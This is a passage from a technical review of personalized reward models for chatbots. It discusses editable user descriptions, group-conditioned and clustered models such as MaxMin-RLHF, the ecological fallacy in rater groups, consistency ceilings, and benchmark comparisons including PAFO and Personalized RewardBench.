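Nam and colleagues suggest showing people their readable descriptions and letting them edit them. But a description may affect the reward model's predictions in ways that don't match what it means to the person. The summarizer learns to write whatever improves those predictions, and its words keep their normal meaning mainly because it is penalized for straying from ordinary language. Nam's team found that weakening this penalty worked better for Pets and PRISM. A phrase could come to stand for some other trait, so a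 person who deleted it would change the predictions in ways they did not intend. To test whether editing works, researchers would have to let people edit their descriptions and check whether the predictions moved closer to their real choices.

Descriptions can also be too vague to correct. One PLUS summary describes a PRISM participant as preferring "a balanced response between detail and brevity". Few people would object to that, so it gives the participant nothing to correct and the reward model little information. A more specific description may reveal more about the person, and unlike a vector, it can be read by anyone who obtains it. Nam and colleagues advise removing sensitive information before training, but this could also remove the facts that best predict some people's choices, such as their religion.

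The reflective dialogue is the only one of the four designs in which real people have corrected the model's guesses about them. Its weakness is that it depends on what people can put into words. One participant in the driving study reported deciding several difficult cases by "first instinct" or "vibes". Such a person has nothing to write in a summary or say in a dialogue, but a vector inferred from their choices could still record the pattern.

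## Groups as a stand-in for individuals

All the models of individuals described so far need answers from the person they represent, and a developer often has few or none. The usual substitute is a model of the person's group. A group-conditioned model learns from the judgments of, say, women or Germans, and makes the same prediction for every member of the group. Groups supply far more data than individuals. If each rater gives 20 labels, 1,000 raters who share a trait supply 20,000.

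Declared groups are based on what raters report on a form, such as their sex, party or country. Discovered groups come from an algorithm that puts together raters who gave similar answers. A developer can know someone's declared group before that person has judged anything, but its members may judge very differently from each other. Members of a discovered group judge alike, at least on the questions the algorithm used, but the developer needs some of a person's answers to place them, and the group has no ready-made name. Unlike a model of either kind of group, a model of individuals can make different predictions for two members of the same group.

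### Sorting raters by their answers

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, discover groups with expectation-maximization, a standard method for data with a hidden label. Here the hidden label is each rater's cluster. If the developer knew the clusters, fitting a reward model to each would be easy, and if the developer had the reward models, so would sorting the raters. The method alternates between the two:

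1. Choose the number of clusters and start with one rough reward model for each.
2. For each rater, work out how probable each reward model makes that rater's recorded choices, and assign the rater to the cluster whose model makes them most probable.
3. Retrain each cluster's reward model on the comparisons of the raters now assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the models settle.

Suppose a rater has made three comparisons. The first cluster's model gives the rater's choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second cluster's model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.336 and 0.12, so the rater joins the first cluster. This is a special case of a personal reward model built as a weighted sum of base functions, in which each cluster's model is a base function and every rater must put all their weight on one of them.

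Chakraborty's team tested this on 60 raters played by GPT-4, with 30 following one written set of preferences and 30 following another. After four rounds, the method had sorted every rater correctly for all three pairs of preferences they tried. But the team had told the algorithm to look for two clusters, and real people follow their tastes less faithfully than a language model follows a prompt. Suppose two clusters always favour opposite responses, but each rater makes their cluster's choice only 60% of the time. Even with perfect reward models and 19 comparisons per person, the median in the PRISM dataset, the method would put about one rater in five in the wrong cluster. Those raters would get a reward model of the opposite tastes, which is worse than a pooled model.

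### Training for the worst-served cluster

With a reward model for each cluster, the developer still has only one chatbot to train. Chakraborty and colleagues take their rule from egalitarian theories of social choice, under which a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. They look for the chatbot π that achieves

maximum over π of [ minimum over u of F_u(π) ]

where F_u(π) is the average reward that cluster u's model gives to the chatbot's responses, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. In each round of training, the algorithm computes this score for every cluster, picks the cluster with the lowest, and adjusts the chatbot towards that cluster's preferences. Once another cluster has the lowest score, the training switches to that one. *MPO* (2025) relates this to the more familiar practice of training on a weighted sum of rewards. Max-min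 training is what results if the weights are always the least favourable ones possible, which puts all the weight on the worst-served cluster.

The team first tried the method on GPT-2, a small, old language model, which they trained to write movie reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a pooled reward model produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. Because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone, one review could please everybody, so the test does not show what happens when two clusters want opposite things.

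The larger tests used Tulu 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and the raters simulated by GPT-4. The team first trained pooled reward models on panels with different proportions of two groups. When the groups were equally large, the pooled model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, it predicted 72% and 42%, which is worse than chance for the minority. This agrees with a theorem in the same paper that a pooled reward model must differ from a distinctive group's own model by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group's share of the panel falls.

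They then trained chatbots and had GPT-4 compare the chatbots' answers with those of the untuned Tulu 2, according to each group's preferences. The table shows the percentage of wins, averaged over the three pairs of groups.

| Training method | Wins, first group | Wins, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Pooled, equal groups | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| Pooled, ten to one | 55.0 | 45.4 |

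Max-min training beats the pooled model for equal groups by about four points for the second group and one for the first. Its 12-point advantage over the ten-to-one model for the second group is a less fair comparison, because the raters that the clustering algorithm sorted were evenly split. Each test used only 50 prompts, so gains of one to four points could be partly luck. The experiments also don't show whether the algorithm would find a cluster that makes up one eleventh of the panel, though a minority that small needs it most.

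The max-min rule has a more basic problem. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the differences between scores, so a developer can add any constant to one cluster's rewards without changing its predictions. Suppose one cluster gives responses A and B rewards of 3 and 1, and a smaller cluster gives them 0 and 1. The lowest reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks B, even if the first cluster contains 99% of the raters. If the developer adds 2 to both of the smaller cluster's rewards, they become 2 and 3. That cluster still prefers B by the same margin, but the lowest reward is now 2 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks A. A developer therefore has to put the clusters' rewards on a common scale before comparing them, as Poddar's team did for individual users. The published max-min algorithm compares average rewards directly.

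### From group averages to members

Most group models use declared groups, because a form is cheap. The argument for them has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Groups differ on average in how they judge.
2. Those differences predict how a particular member will judge.
3. So a model of the group can speak for its members.

There is good evidence that groups differ on average, such as the gap between LGBTQ+ raters and others in the toxicity set. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence conference, AAAI, 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. With other traits held fixed, men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants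 did, and conservatives 27% more than liberals. But Biester and colleagues found no significant difference between male and female raters on four language tasks.

The argument can fail when it moves from groups to their members. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring how an individual behaves from their group's average behavior. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trace the idea to a 1950 paper by W. S. Robinson.

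The odds from the toxicity set show how groups can differ without group membership helping to guess an individual's label. If 30% of other raters call a comment toxic, 1.64 times the odds means that 41% of LGBTQ+ raters do. Most people in both groups still don't call the comment toxic, so the best guess for any single rater in either group is "not toxic".

On a more divisive comment, knowing a rater's group does change the prediction. If 45% of other raters call a comment toxic, the same odds ratio implies that 57% of LGBTQ+ raters do, so a group model would predict "toxic" for all LGBTQ+ raters and be wrong about 43% of them. The second premise then holds weakly, and the conclusion is still doubtful, because the model assigns a large minority of the group a judgment opposite to their own.

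Ratings on a scale behave the same way. Suppose two equally large groups rate comments 1.2 and 1.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, and individual ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 1.3. Predicting the overall average for everyone gives a typical (root mean squared) error of 1.32. Predicting each group's average reduces it to 1.30.

Members of the same group do differ this much. Ali's team measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.38 among women and the same among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.44 among Black participants and 0.35 among White participants.

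### Adding groups to a model of individuals

Orlikowski and his co-authors tested whether knowing a rater's groups improves a model that already learns from that rater's labels. Their sample of the toxicity set had 5,002 raters, 22,360 comments and 111,780 labels, or about 22 per rater. They reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic. Their baseline was the multi-task model of Davani and colleagues, which has a separate output for each rater.

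They then inserted an extra layer for each group, such as raters aged 25 to 34, between the language model and the outputs. The members of a group share its layer, so all their labels train it. The team did this separately for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. Each extra layer adds about 590,000 weights, which might improve a model even if the groupings were meaningless. To separate the effect of the extra weights from that of the groupings, the team trained a control version with raters randomly shuffled among groups of the same sizes.

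The test comments were new to the raters, but the raters were all in the training data. Each model went through three rounds of four-fold cross-validation, so every comment served as test data once per round. The scores are macro F1 out of 100, which weights the toxic and non-toxic classes equally.

| Group | Raters | Rater outputs only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
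| Women | 2,450 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Men | 2,116 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Nonbinary raters | 23 | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 489 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 65 or older | 119 | 63.3 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| Did not finish high school | 25 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 60.2 |

None of the differences between models was statistically significant, and for most groups the shuffled version had the highest average. The larger gains for small groups are unreliable because those groups' scores varied by five points or more from run to run.

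Each fold had about 17 training labels per rater, so the result shows only that group membership adds nothing noticeable to about 17 of a person's own labels. Group membership may still help when a developer has no labels from the person. Gordon's team reduced error from 0.81 with declared groups alone to 0.61 by adding rater vectors, but they did not test rater vectors without groups, so their results do not conflict with this one.

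Orlikowski and colleagues also point out two ways their test could miss a real effect. Single traits may be too coarse, since being a man may mean something different for a man with a doctorate than for one who left school early. And the toxicity set covers many kinds of toxic comments, whereas group differences are larger when a text attacks the group in question.

### Trait profiles that identify the rater

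A second study by an overlapping team, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), dealt with the coarseness by using combinations of traits, and also tested new raters. It combined five public datasets with 147,297 labels from about 2,600 raters, all with a recorded age, gender, race and level of education. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict the label each rater gave. The model received either the text alone or the text with a line listing the rater's four traits, an ID number, or both.

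The team split each dataset in two ways. In the split by text, about 70% of the texts went into training and 20% into the test, and the same raters could appear in both. In the split by rater, none of the test raters appeared in training, but the texts they rated could appear there with other raters' labels.

| Task | What the raters judged | Texts | Labels per rater | Raters in training (split by rater) | New raters in test |
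|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | tweets | 1,993 | 48 | 182 | 53 |
| Offensiveness | Reddit comments | 1,500 | 50 | 183 | 53 |
| Politeness | emails | 3,718 | 50 | 354 | 102 |
| Safety | conversations with a chatbot | 350 | 350 | 86 | 25 |
| Sentiment | tweets | 14,071 | 41 | 1,036 | 297 |

The researchers trained each version 30 times with different random seeds to detect small differences. In the split by text, adding traits to the text improved predictions in all five tasks, but adding ID numbers improved them far more. Adding both did no better than adding the ID alone. In the split by rater, no version did noticeably better than the one with only the text. This is expected for ID numbers, because a new rater's ID carries no information. But traits should have helped with new raters if the model had learned how traits relate to judgments.

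Orlikowski and colleagues concluded that, in the split by text, the model had learned to recognise individual raters from their traits and had learned little about groups. In the offensiveness data, 17 raters were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree. A model that has seen his labels in training can identify him from that description. The team therefore compared raters whose combination of traits was unique with raters who had one of the most common combinations. The traits improved predictions substantially for the unique raters but produced no consistent gain for the others, whose combinations do describe groups.

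The same mechanism may have inflated the accuracy of Gordon's group-only model, because its test raters were also in the training data and the model received six traits for each. If so, 0.81 is too optimistic for a newcomer when a developer knows only their declared traits.

The study is limited to four traits and to raters living in the United States, and nearly all the runs used one model, with a small check on a second. The paper also gives another possible explanation for the result for unique raters: people with rare combinations of traits may have had more formative experiences, so their traits may reveal more about them.

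Models with ID numbers were also better at predicting how ratings would spread on texts that divided the raters, though these texts remained harder than agreed ones. Individual modelling doesn't always help on contested texts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested models on HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts in which 42.6% of disagreement is between "hateful" and "offensive". A classifier trained on majority labels was 22 points less accurate on disputed posts than on agreed ones, and the gap was 28 points for a model with a separate output for each rater. The majority classifier was also much more confident in its mistakes between these two labels, averaging 0.71 against 0.50 for the model with rater outputs. The rater outputs are therefore of some use as a warning of possible mistakes, even where their predictions are worse.

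### When the text is about the group

The case for using raters' declared groups to predict their judgments is strongest when a text attacks one of those groups. If 80% of the targeted group and 30% of everyone else find a comment toxic, knowing that a rater belongs to the group changes the best guess from "not toxic" to "toxic", which is right for four members in five. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that the judgments of targeted group members should also get more weight because they suffer the harm and usually know more about it.

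Their system, which they tested on the toxicity set, works in three steps. First, a language model reads a comment and names the groups it may harm. Software then finds the raters whose declared traits put them in one of those groups. Finally, another language model predicts how each of those raters would rate the comment, using one sentence that lists their traits and another that gives their answers to a survey about life online. The survey asked, for example, whether they think toxic posts are a problem and which kinds of site they use. On 100 comments the team labelled by hand, the first step named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of the right groups 81% of the time.

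The table shows the mean absolute error in predicting individual ratings for all raters, on the scale from 0 to 4.

| Information about the rater | MAE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Declared traits | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Declared traits and survey answers | 0.69 |

Here IDs made predictions worse and traits made them better, which looks like the reverse of Orlikowski's results. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their model can't make much use of an arbitrary ID because it takes all its input as text, unlike Gordon's model, which has rater vectors.

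The gain from traits and survey answers together may also come partly from recognising individuals. Fewer than 9% of the combinations belonged to more than one rater, and the team split the data by comment, so most test raters had rated other comments in training. A model that used only race, social media use and the rater's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem is a better guide to what groups contribute. On average, 31 raters shared each combination, although the sizes varied greatly. This model scored 0.79, an improvement of 0.09 on the text alone, which happens to equal the gain from declared groups in Gordon's study.

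The survey question about toxic posts was the most useful single item, ahead of race. It asks for an opinion on the subject being rated, so it is more like a first rating than a demographic trait. A developer who can ask only one question may learn more by asking about that subject than by asking for someone's age or sex.

For raters who belonged to the group that a comment targeted, using their traits and survey answers cut the model's error from 0.89 to 0.73 on individual ratings, and from 0.76 to 0.59 on the group's average rating. The individual gain is 18%, slightly less than the 22% for all raters, so these results don't show that knowing a rater's traits helps more when the text is about their group. According to the paper, though, members of targeted groups are scarce in the training data and so harder to predict. The model also predicted the spread of ratings within the targeted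 group 28% better than the baseline did, which matters because disagreement among members is a reason to doubt any single verdict on their behalf.

Fleisig's team warn against treating a group as if it had one opinion, and against using such predictions in place of recruiting more people from small groups. They propose using the model to find comments on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, then collecting more ratings from that group or letting its members decide. A wrong prediction would then waste some raters' time or miss a comment that needed further review, but it wouldn't override a rating that anyone had given.

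### Training a chatbot on one group's feedback

Ali and colleagues tested how feedback from a single group changes a chatbot. Each participant rated five responses on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The team took equal numbers of ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group's ratings. They repeated this with seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and used GPT-4o mini to score the results.

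Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal feedback scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative feedback, and the gap was similar between models trained on White and Black feedback, with the former scoring higher. In each case, the group that judged the original responses more harshly produced the better-scoring model, perhaps because strict raters flag more responses to avoid. The effects were limited to the quality the raters had judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not change emotional awareness.

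These results support the premise that groups differ on average, and show that training passes the difference on to the chatbot. They don't show whether the chatbot suits the group's members, because GPT-4o mini scored all the models by one standard. Although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, a conservative participant might well find the model trained on conservative feedback the more emotionally aware of the two. To test that, the team would have had to ask members of each group to compare the models.

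How developers combined the ratings mattered more than which group gave them. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 24 points compared with the untuned model, while training on majority votes lowered it by 16 points. That gap is more than twice the gap between training on women's feedback and training on men's.

### When a group model is defensible

The ecological fallacy can't arise when the question is about the group itself. A developer who uses group preference optimization to predict a country's survey results doesn't need to know who gave which answer. A group model becomes questionable when someone treats its output as the opinion of an individual member.

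A group's average can still be a sensible starting guess for a person who has given few ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues grant in their 2023 paper that group traits can serve as base rates, and the shrinkage formula from the PEBS method gives a rough estimate of how much they help. The table uses the earlier example, in which the standard deviation is 10 points for raters' generosity and 20 for single ratings. It shows the typical error in estimating one person's generosity when the estimate starts from the average of everyone, or from the average of the person's group when group membership accounts for a tenth or half of the variance between people.

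| Ratings from the person | Start from everyone | Group explains a tenth | Group explains half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.1 |

Asking which group a rater belongs to is hardly worthwhile if the group explains little of the variance, even when the rater is completely new. If the group explains half the variance, knowing it helps a lot at first, but most of the advantage is gone after 16 ratings. Differences that large are most likely for comments that attack a group. For general comments, the 2023 and 2025 experiments suggest differences closer to those in the middle column, or smaller.

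The negative results are least informative about country, because all the raters in both of Orlikowski's studies lived in the United States. Differences between countries could be larger, since people in different countries may differ in language, law and religion at once. Ali's study covers the United States and Germany, and it lists significant effects for gender, age, politics and ethnicity but none for country. However, both countries are rich and Western, and every prompt was about gender.

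The 23 nonbinary raters in Orlikowski's 2023 sample gave under half a percent of the labels, so a pooled model would barely reflect their judgments, and about 20 labels each is little data for individual models. Sharing data among them is reasonable, but the group's average then rests on 23 people. The scores for this group also varied by six or seven points from run to run, so the experiment could not have detected a modest benefit or harm. Recruiting more nonbinary raters would help this group more than any choice of model.

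Using a group model to predict an individual's preferences is hard to defend once a developer has a reasonable number of that person's own answers, or when the model gives one verdict for a group whose members disagree. Groups discovered by clustering people's answers avoid part of this problem because a person's answers determine their group, but someone whose tastes fall between two clusters is still assigned the opinions of one of them.

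Developers can run two checks on their own data before relying on a group model. They can shuffle the group labels, as Orlikowski's team did in 2023, to see whether a gain comes from the groups or just from extra weights. They can also test on new raters, as a 2025 study did, to see whether the model has learned about groups or only about the individual raters in its training data. Neither study combined the checks. A developer who did would want real group labels to beat shuffled ones on new raters.

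## How well the models extrapolate to new cases and new raters

Orlikowski's team tested models on new raters, which is one kind of extrapolation, or prediction beyond a model's training data. Developers need at least four kinds. A model may have to predict how a known rater would judge a new item, how a new rater would judge given a few of their answers, how a new rater would judge given only their traits, or how anyone would judge a new topic.

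| What is new | What the model has to go on | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| The item | the same rater's earlier judgments | jury learning, the Learning With Disagreements competition |
| The rater, who gives a few answers | those answers and other people's judgments | PAL, LoRe, Meta Reward Modeling, PLUS, group preference optimization |
| The rater, who gives only traits | judgments by people with similar traits | Orlikowski's five-dataset study |
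| The topic | judgments on other topics | PLUS (rabbits and birds), *PRISM-X* |

Most of the evidence comes from tests on new items and on new raters who give a few answers. Fewer tests cover raters known only by their traits, and even fewer cover real people's answers on new topics.

Accuracy on new items is a poor guide to accuracy on new raters. In Orlikowski's five datasets, a rater's ID number helped more than anything else when the texts were new, but was useless when the raters were new. The error of 0.61 in the jury learning test also comes from new comments scored by raters whose other ratings had trained the model. What the model learned about a rater's strictness helps it predict that rater's score for the next comment, but not anyone else's scores.

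Success with new raters also doesn't show that a model can handle new items, because tests on new raters often reuse old items, as the tests of Orlikowski's team and of group preference optimization probably did. A model can learn that most people find a particular comment toxic and predict the same for a new rater. That is good enough for a survey with fixed questions, but a content filter may need to predict a new rater's judgment of a comment that nobody has rated.

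Cai and colleagues use "unseen users" for people who are absent from training but supply a few preferences at test time. The accuracy they report for these people does not apply to someone who has given no preferences, whom the model can only treat as typical.

Extrapolation to new topics is harder to test because researchers usually split comments or conversations at random, so every test item closely resembles some of the training data. Suppose a forum's raters have judged comments about football and films, and then an election brings comments about immigrants. The raters' strictness may carry over, but their past ratings contain little information about how they see insults to immigrants.

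### The ceiling that inconsistent raters set

No model can predict a person's choices better than that person's own consistency allows. Suppose a rater who compared the same two responses many times would pick A 80% of the time. The best prediction is always A, and it is right 80% of the time. If the rater makes the comparison twice, the two answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. When p is the chance that the rater makes their usual choice,

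ceiling = p  and  repeat rate = p² + (1 − p)²

The ceiling on a model's accuracy is higher than the rate at which raters repeat their own answers, because a prediction only has to match one erratic answer, while a repeat requires two erratic answers to match.

Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which brings a rater's repeat rate closer to the ceiling on a model's accuracy. If a rater is certain about half of all comparisons and chooses at random on the rest, they repeat 75% of their choices, and a perfect model also predicts 75% of them. If the same rater were equally unsure about every comparison, a repeat rate of 75% would put the ceiling at 85%. A repeat rate therefore gives a range for the ceiling, in this case 75% to 85%.

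Measured figures are scarce. Xu and Jurgens cite a figure that raters contradict themselves about a quarter of the time, which gives the range of 75% to 85% if it holds for choices between two responses. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues measured consistency by having participants talk to four versions of a chatbot, rate each conversation on a slider and also rank the four. The highest-rated version was also ranked first in 68.8% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

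Their other measure, Kendall's tau, can be used to estimate a ceiling for comparisons of two responses. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.57, so, ignoring ties, the slider and the ranking agreed on about 78.5% of pairs. By the same reasoning as above, the ceiling lies between about 79% and 88%.

This estimate is rough. Participants gave both answers in one session, so they could remember the first when giving the second, and they might agree with themselves less after a month. On the other hand, a slider and a ranking are different tasks, and people may make mistakes when translating one into the other. The four chatbots were also closely related, which probably made them harder to tell apart than the 21 models in the original PRISM data.

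Accuracies in the 60s and 70s are better than they look, because even the rough estimate of the ceiling is below 100%. A pooled model that predicts 64% of PRISM choices has covered between a third and a half of the distance from chance to the ceiling. GPT-4.1 predicted 74.4% of new participants' choices without any information about the participants, which leaves only about 4 to 13 points for personal information to add.

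Simulated users choose consistently unless researchers add noise, so they don't limit a model's accuracy the way real people do. PAL's 92.8% on artificial summary preferences therefore can't be compared directly with the 65% that similar methods reach on real people. The gap comes partly from the models' failure to learn people's tastes and partly from people's inconsistent choices.

### Eight methods on the same three datasets

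*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on the same three datasets, whereas most teams test their own method on data they chose themselves. The methods included a pooled reward model, a separate reward model for each user, a model that reads the user's ID number in the prompt, a model that learns a vector for each user, VPL and group preference optimization. Another method shows a language model the user's three past choices on the most similar prompts. All the methods used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as the base model.

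Only one of the datasets contains choices by real people.

| | P-SOUPS | Reddit summaries | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated users with opposed tastes | the 5 paid workers with the most labels | 8 existing reward models acting as users |
| Comparisons | 53,000 | 179,000 | 333,000 |
| Comparisons on which any user disagrees | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Comparisons on which at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
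| How often the majority choice matches a given user's | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |

Dong's team measured accuracy as the share of each known user's choices that a model predicted correctly, averaged over users. Differences between methods reached 36% where users strongly disagreed, but a bad method can widen that gap as easily as a good one. Retrieval scored close to chance on every dataset, which the team attributes to the small language model. On the Reddit summaries, all the other methods performed about equally well.

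The model with a vector for each user was the most accurate on all three datasets, beating the second-best approach, separate reward models, by up to 6%. Separate models unsurprisingly did well here, because each user supplied thousands of comparisons, compared with a median of 19 in PRISM.

Dong and colleagues explain the pattern by "room for personalization", the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and individual users' consistency. On the Reddit summaries, the majority choice already matches each worker's choice 81–87% of the time. They assume that people's consistency is at most 0.9, which leaves room for a gain of only 3 to 9 points. The 0.9 comes from a reliability coefficient used in survey research, not from repeated choices, so the true room could be smaller or larger. The two synthetic datasets have perfectly consistent users and much more room, and personal models gained much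 more on them.

The team also tested the methods on new Personal-LLM users, who supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. Group preference optimization came close to the accuracy of separate reward models trained on a user's full data, while copying the reward model of the most similar known user barely improved on the pooled model. On P-SOUPS, however, group preference optimization had failed to learn known users' preferences, even with more data. Its success with new users may be partly due to their perfect consistency, since 30 comparisons from a user who makes no mistakes contain more information than 30 from a person.

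Dong's team took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual users' choices to see what else personalization changes. They then ran it on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, with separate parts for chat, reasoning and safety. Accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. The drop was large after fine-tuning on the two synthetic datasets, where the model also learned the most about its users, but accuracy stayed about the same after fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries.

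A lower score means that the personal reward model more often prefers the unsafe or badly reasoned response, so a chatbot trained on its scores could learn the same faults. But the experiment compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, so it does not show how much of the loss came from personalization and how much from further training on a narrow dataset. A pooled model fine-tuned on the same comparisons might also lose some of this ability.

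### Users whose tastes few others share

One of the eight users in Personal-LLM agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. In Dong's test, the pooled model failed for this user, a separate reward model worked well, and the model with a vector for each user only partly succeeded. Averaging the results over all eight users hides most of these differences.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, computed a support rate for each user, which measures how common that user's preferences are in the training population. They found that accuracy rose strongly with support rate in personal models as well as pooled ones. On Personal-LLM, they defined the minority as the 15% of users with the lowest support rates. On a second dataset, DSP, they assigned each user one of five preference types. Three types, with 5% of users each, formed the minority, and the other two had 25% and 60%.

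| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| Group preference optimization | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| Vector for each user | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Vector, with extra weight on the minority | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

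The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly. Four of the six minority scores in the first three rows are far below 50%, which means that these models were predicting the majority's taste for people with the opposite taste. VPL and group preference optimization receive information about each user, but this did not improve their predictions for the minority. On Personal-LLM, both did worse than the pooled model.

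The cause is the same as for rare concerns in LoRe. Common preferences dominate the training loss, so a model may never learn an unusual taste even if it can represent it.

PAFO deals with this in three steps. It first trains one model on everybody, then fine-tunes a specialist copy on each minority group alone. Finally, it trains a single model on both users' actual choices and the probabilities that the specialist for each user's group gave to those choices. Developers need group labels only during training. The specialist for the Personal-LLM minority correctly predicted 86.7% of that group's choices, about 12 points more than the final model. But that specialist predicted only 74.5% of the majority's choices, and the equivalent figure on DSP was 49.4%.

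The users in Personal-LLM are artificial and never contradict themselves, so a low score there is a failure of the model. In Cai's PRISM test, the low scores for the worst-predicted tenth of participants could have been largely due to chance. But the Personal-LLM researchers knew how common each user's preferences were, whereas a developer with 19 answers from a real person would struggle to tell an unusual rater from a careless one. A specialist model trained on careless raters would learn noise.

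Demographic audits can miss this kind of failure, since a user's support rate need not follow age, sex or any other declared trait.

### Pairs that differ in what one person wanted

A reward model can score well on ordinary preference data by recognizing good answers, without learning anything about individuals. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test where this is not enough. They started from LaMP-QA, a dataset that pairs each question with the user's earlier posts and a list of criteria for what that user wants in an answer. The test has 2,830 questions about arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture.

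Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote two answers to each question. It followed the user's criteria in the first and was instructed to avoid them in the second. In one case, a user has a problem at work, and one criterion concerns communication with their supervisor. The first answer encourages a planned conversation with the supervisor, and the second gives narrow technical advice. A reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher.

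Five people then scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the team had the model rewrite any unsatisfactory ones. The first answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for meeting the user's criteria in the three subject areas, and the second answers averaged 1.44 to 1.49. For factuality, relevance and helpfulness, the first answers averaged 4.89 to 4.99 and the second 4.30 to 4.72.

The scores support the claim that the answers differ mostly in personal fit, but not the paper's conclusion that they differ only in personal fit, because the second answers are also a little worse in general. In society and culture, helpfulness was 4.97 for the first answers and 4.30 for the second. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of function words (such as "the" and "of") told the two answers apart 61–65% of the time after training on part of the benchmark, so a model tuned on similar pairs could reach accuracy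 in the low 60s on style alone. The reward models in the main test had no such training, though, and their accuracy hardly changed when another model paraphrased every answer.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that some of the models judged correctly. The first four models received no information about the user.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
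| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| InternLM2 reward model (7 billion parameters) | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the user's criteria | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

The best score, 76%, came from a model given no information about the person. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal criteria, such as advising the user to talk to their supervisor, overlap with general good sense. A model could raise the score to 98–99% by working out the user's criteria. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the answers, which may have helped it recognize them.

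The ceiling here is close to 100% because fixed criteria, rather than a user's choices, determine which answer is correct. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether a model can infer and apply someone's stated preferences, but it doesn't measure how well the model would predict that person's actual choices.

The usual personal reward models did poorly. The benchmark has only one question per user and no past choices, so the methods had to be adapted. PAL, for example, normally fits a weight for each known user, but here a small network predicted the weights from the user's past posts. The models were also trained on a different dataset, in which people compare chatbots. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, PAL scored 49–51%, no better than chance, while VPL and group preference optimization scored between 58% and 68%. A pooled model on a smaller base scored 69–71%. The test combines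 two of the hardest kinds of extrapolation, because the users are new and have supplied text but no judgments, and the training data may not cover their topics.

Putting the user's past posts directly into the input made general reward models less accurate. The models did better when a separate model, trained on other users, first turned the posts into a list of the user's likely criteria. This usually restored the lost accuracy, and often made the models more accurate than they were with no information about the user.

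Ma's team also checked whether reward models that score well on the benchmark lead to better chatbots. They used each of six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers and to train a small chatbot, then compared the resulting rankings with the benchmark's. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, higher than for two older tests but weak for a comparison of six models. The reward model with the lowest benchmark scores produced the second-best results in both settings.

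### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* is the only one of these studies in which the people whose data trained the personal model came back to judge its results. The original PRISM data dates from 2023, and in 2025 Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants from 52 countries.

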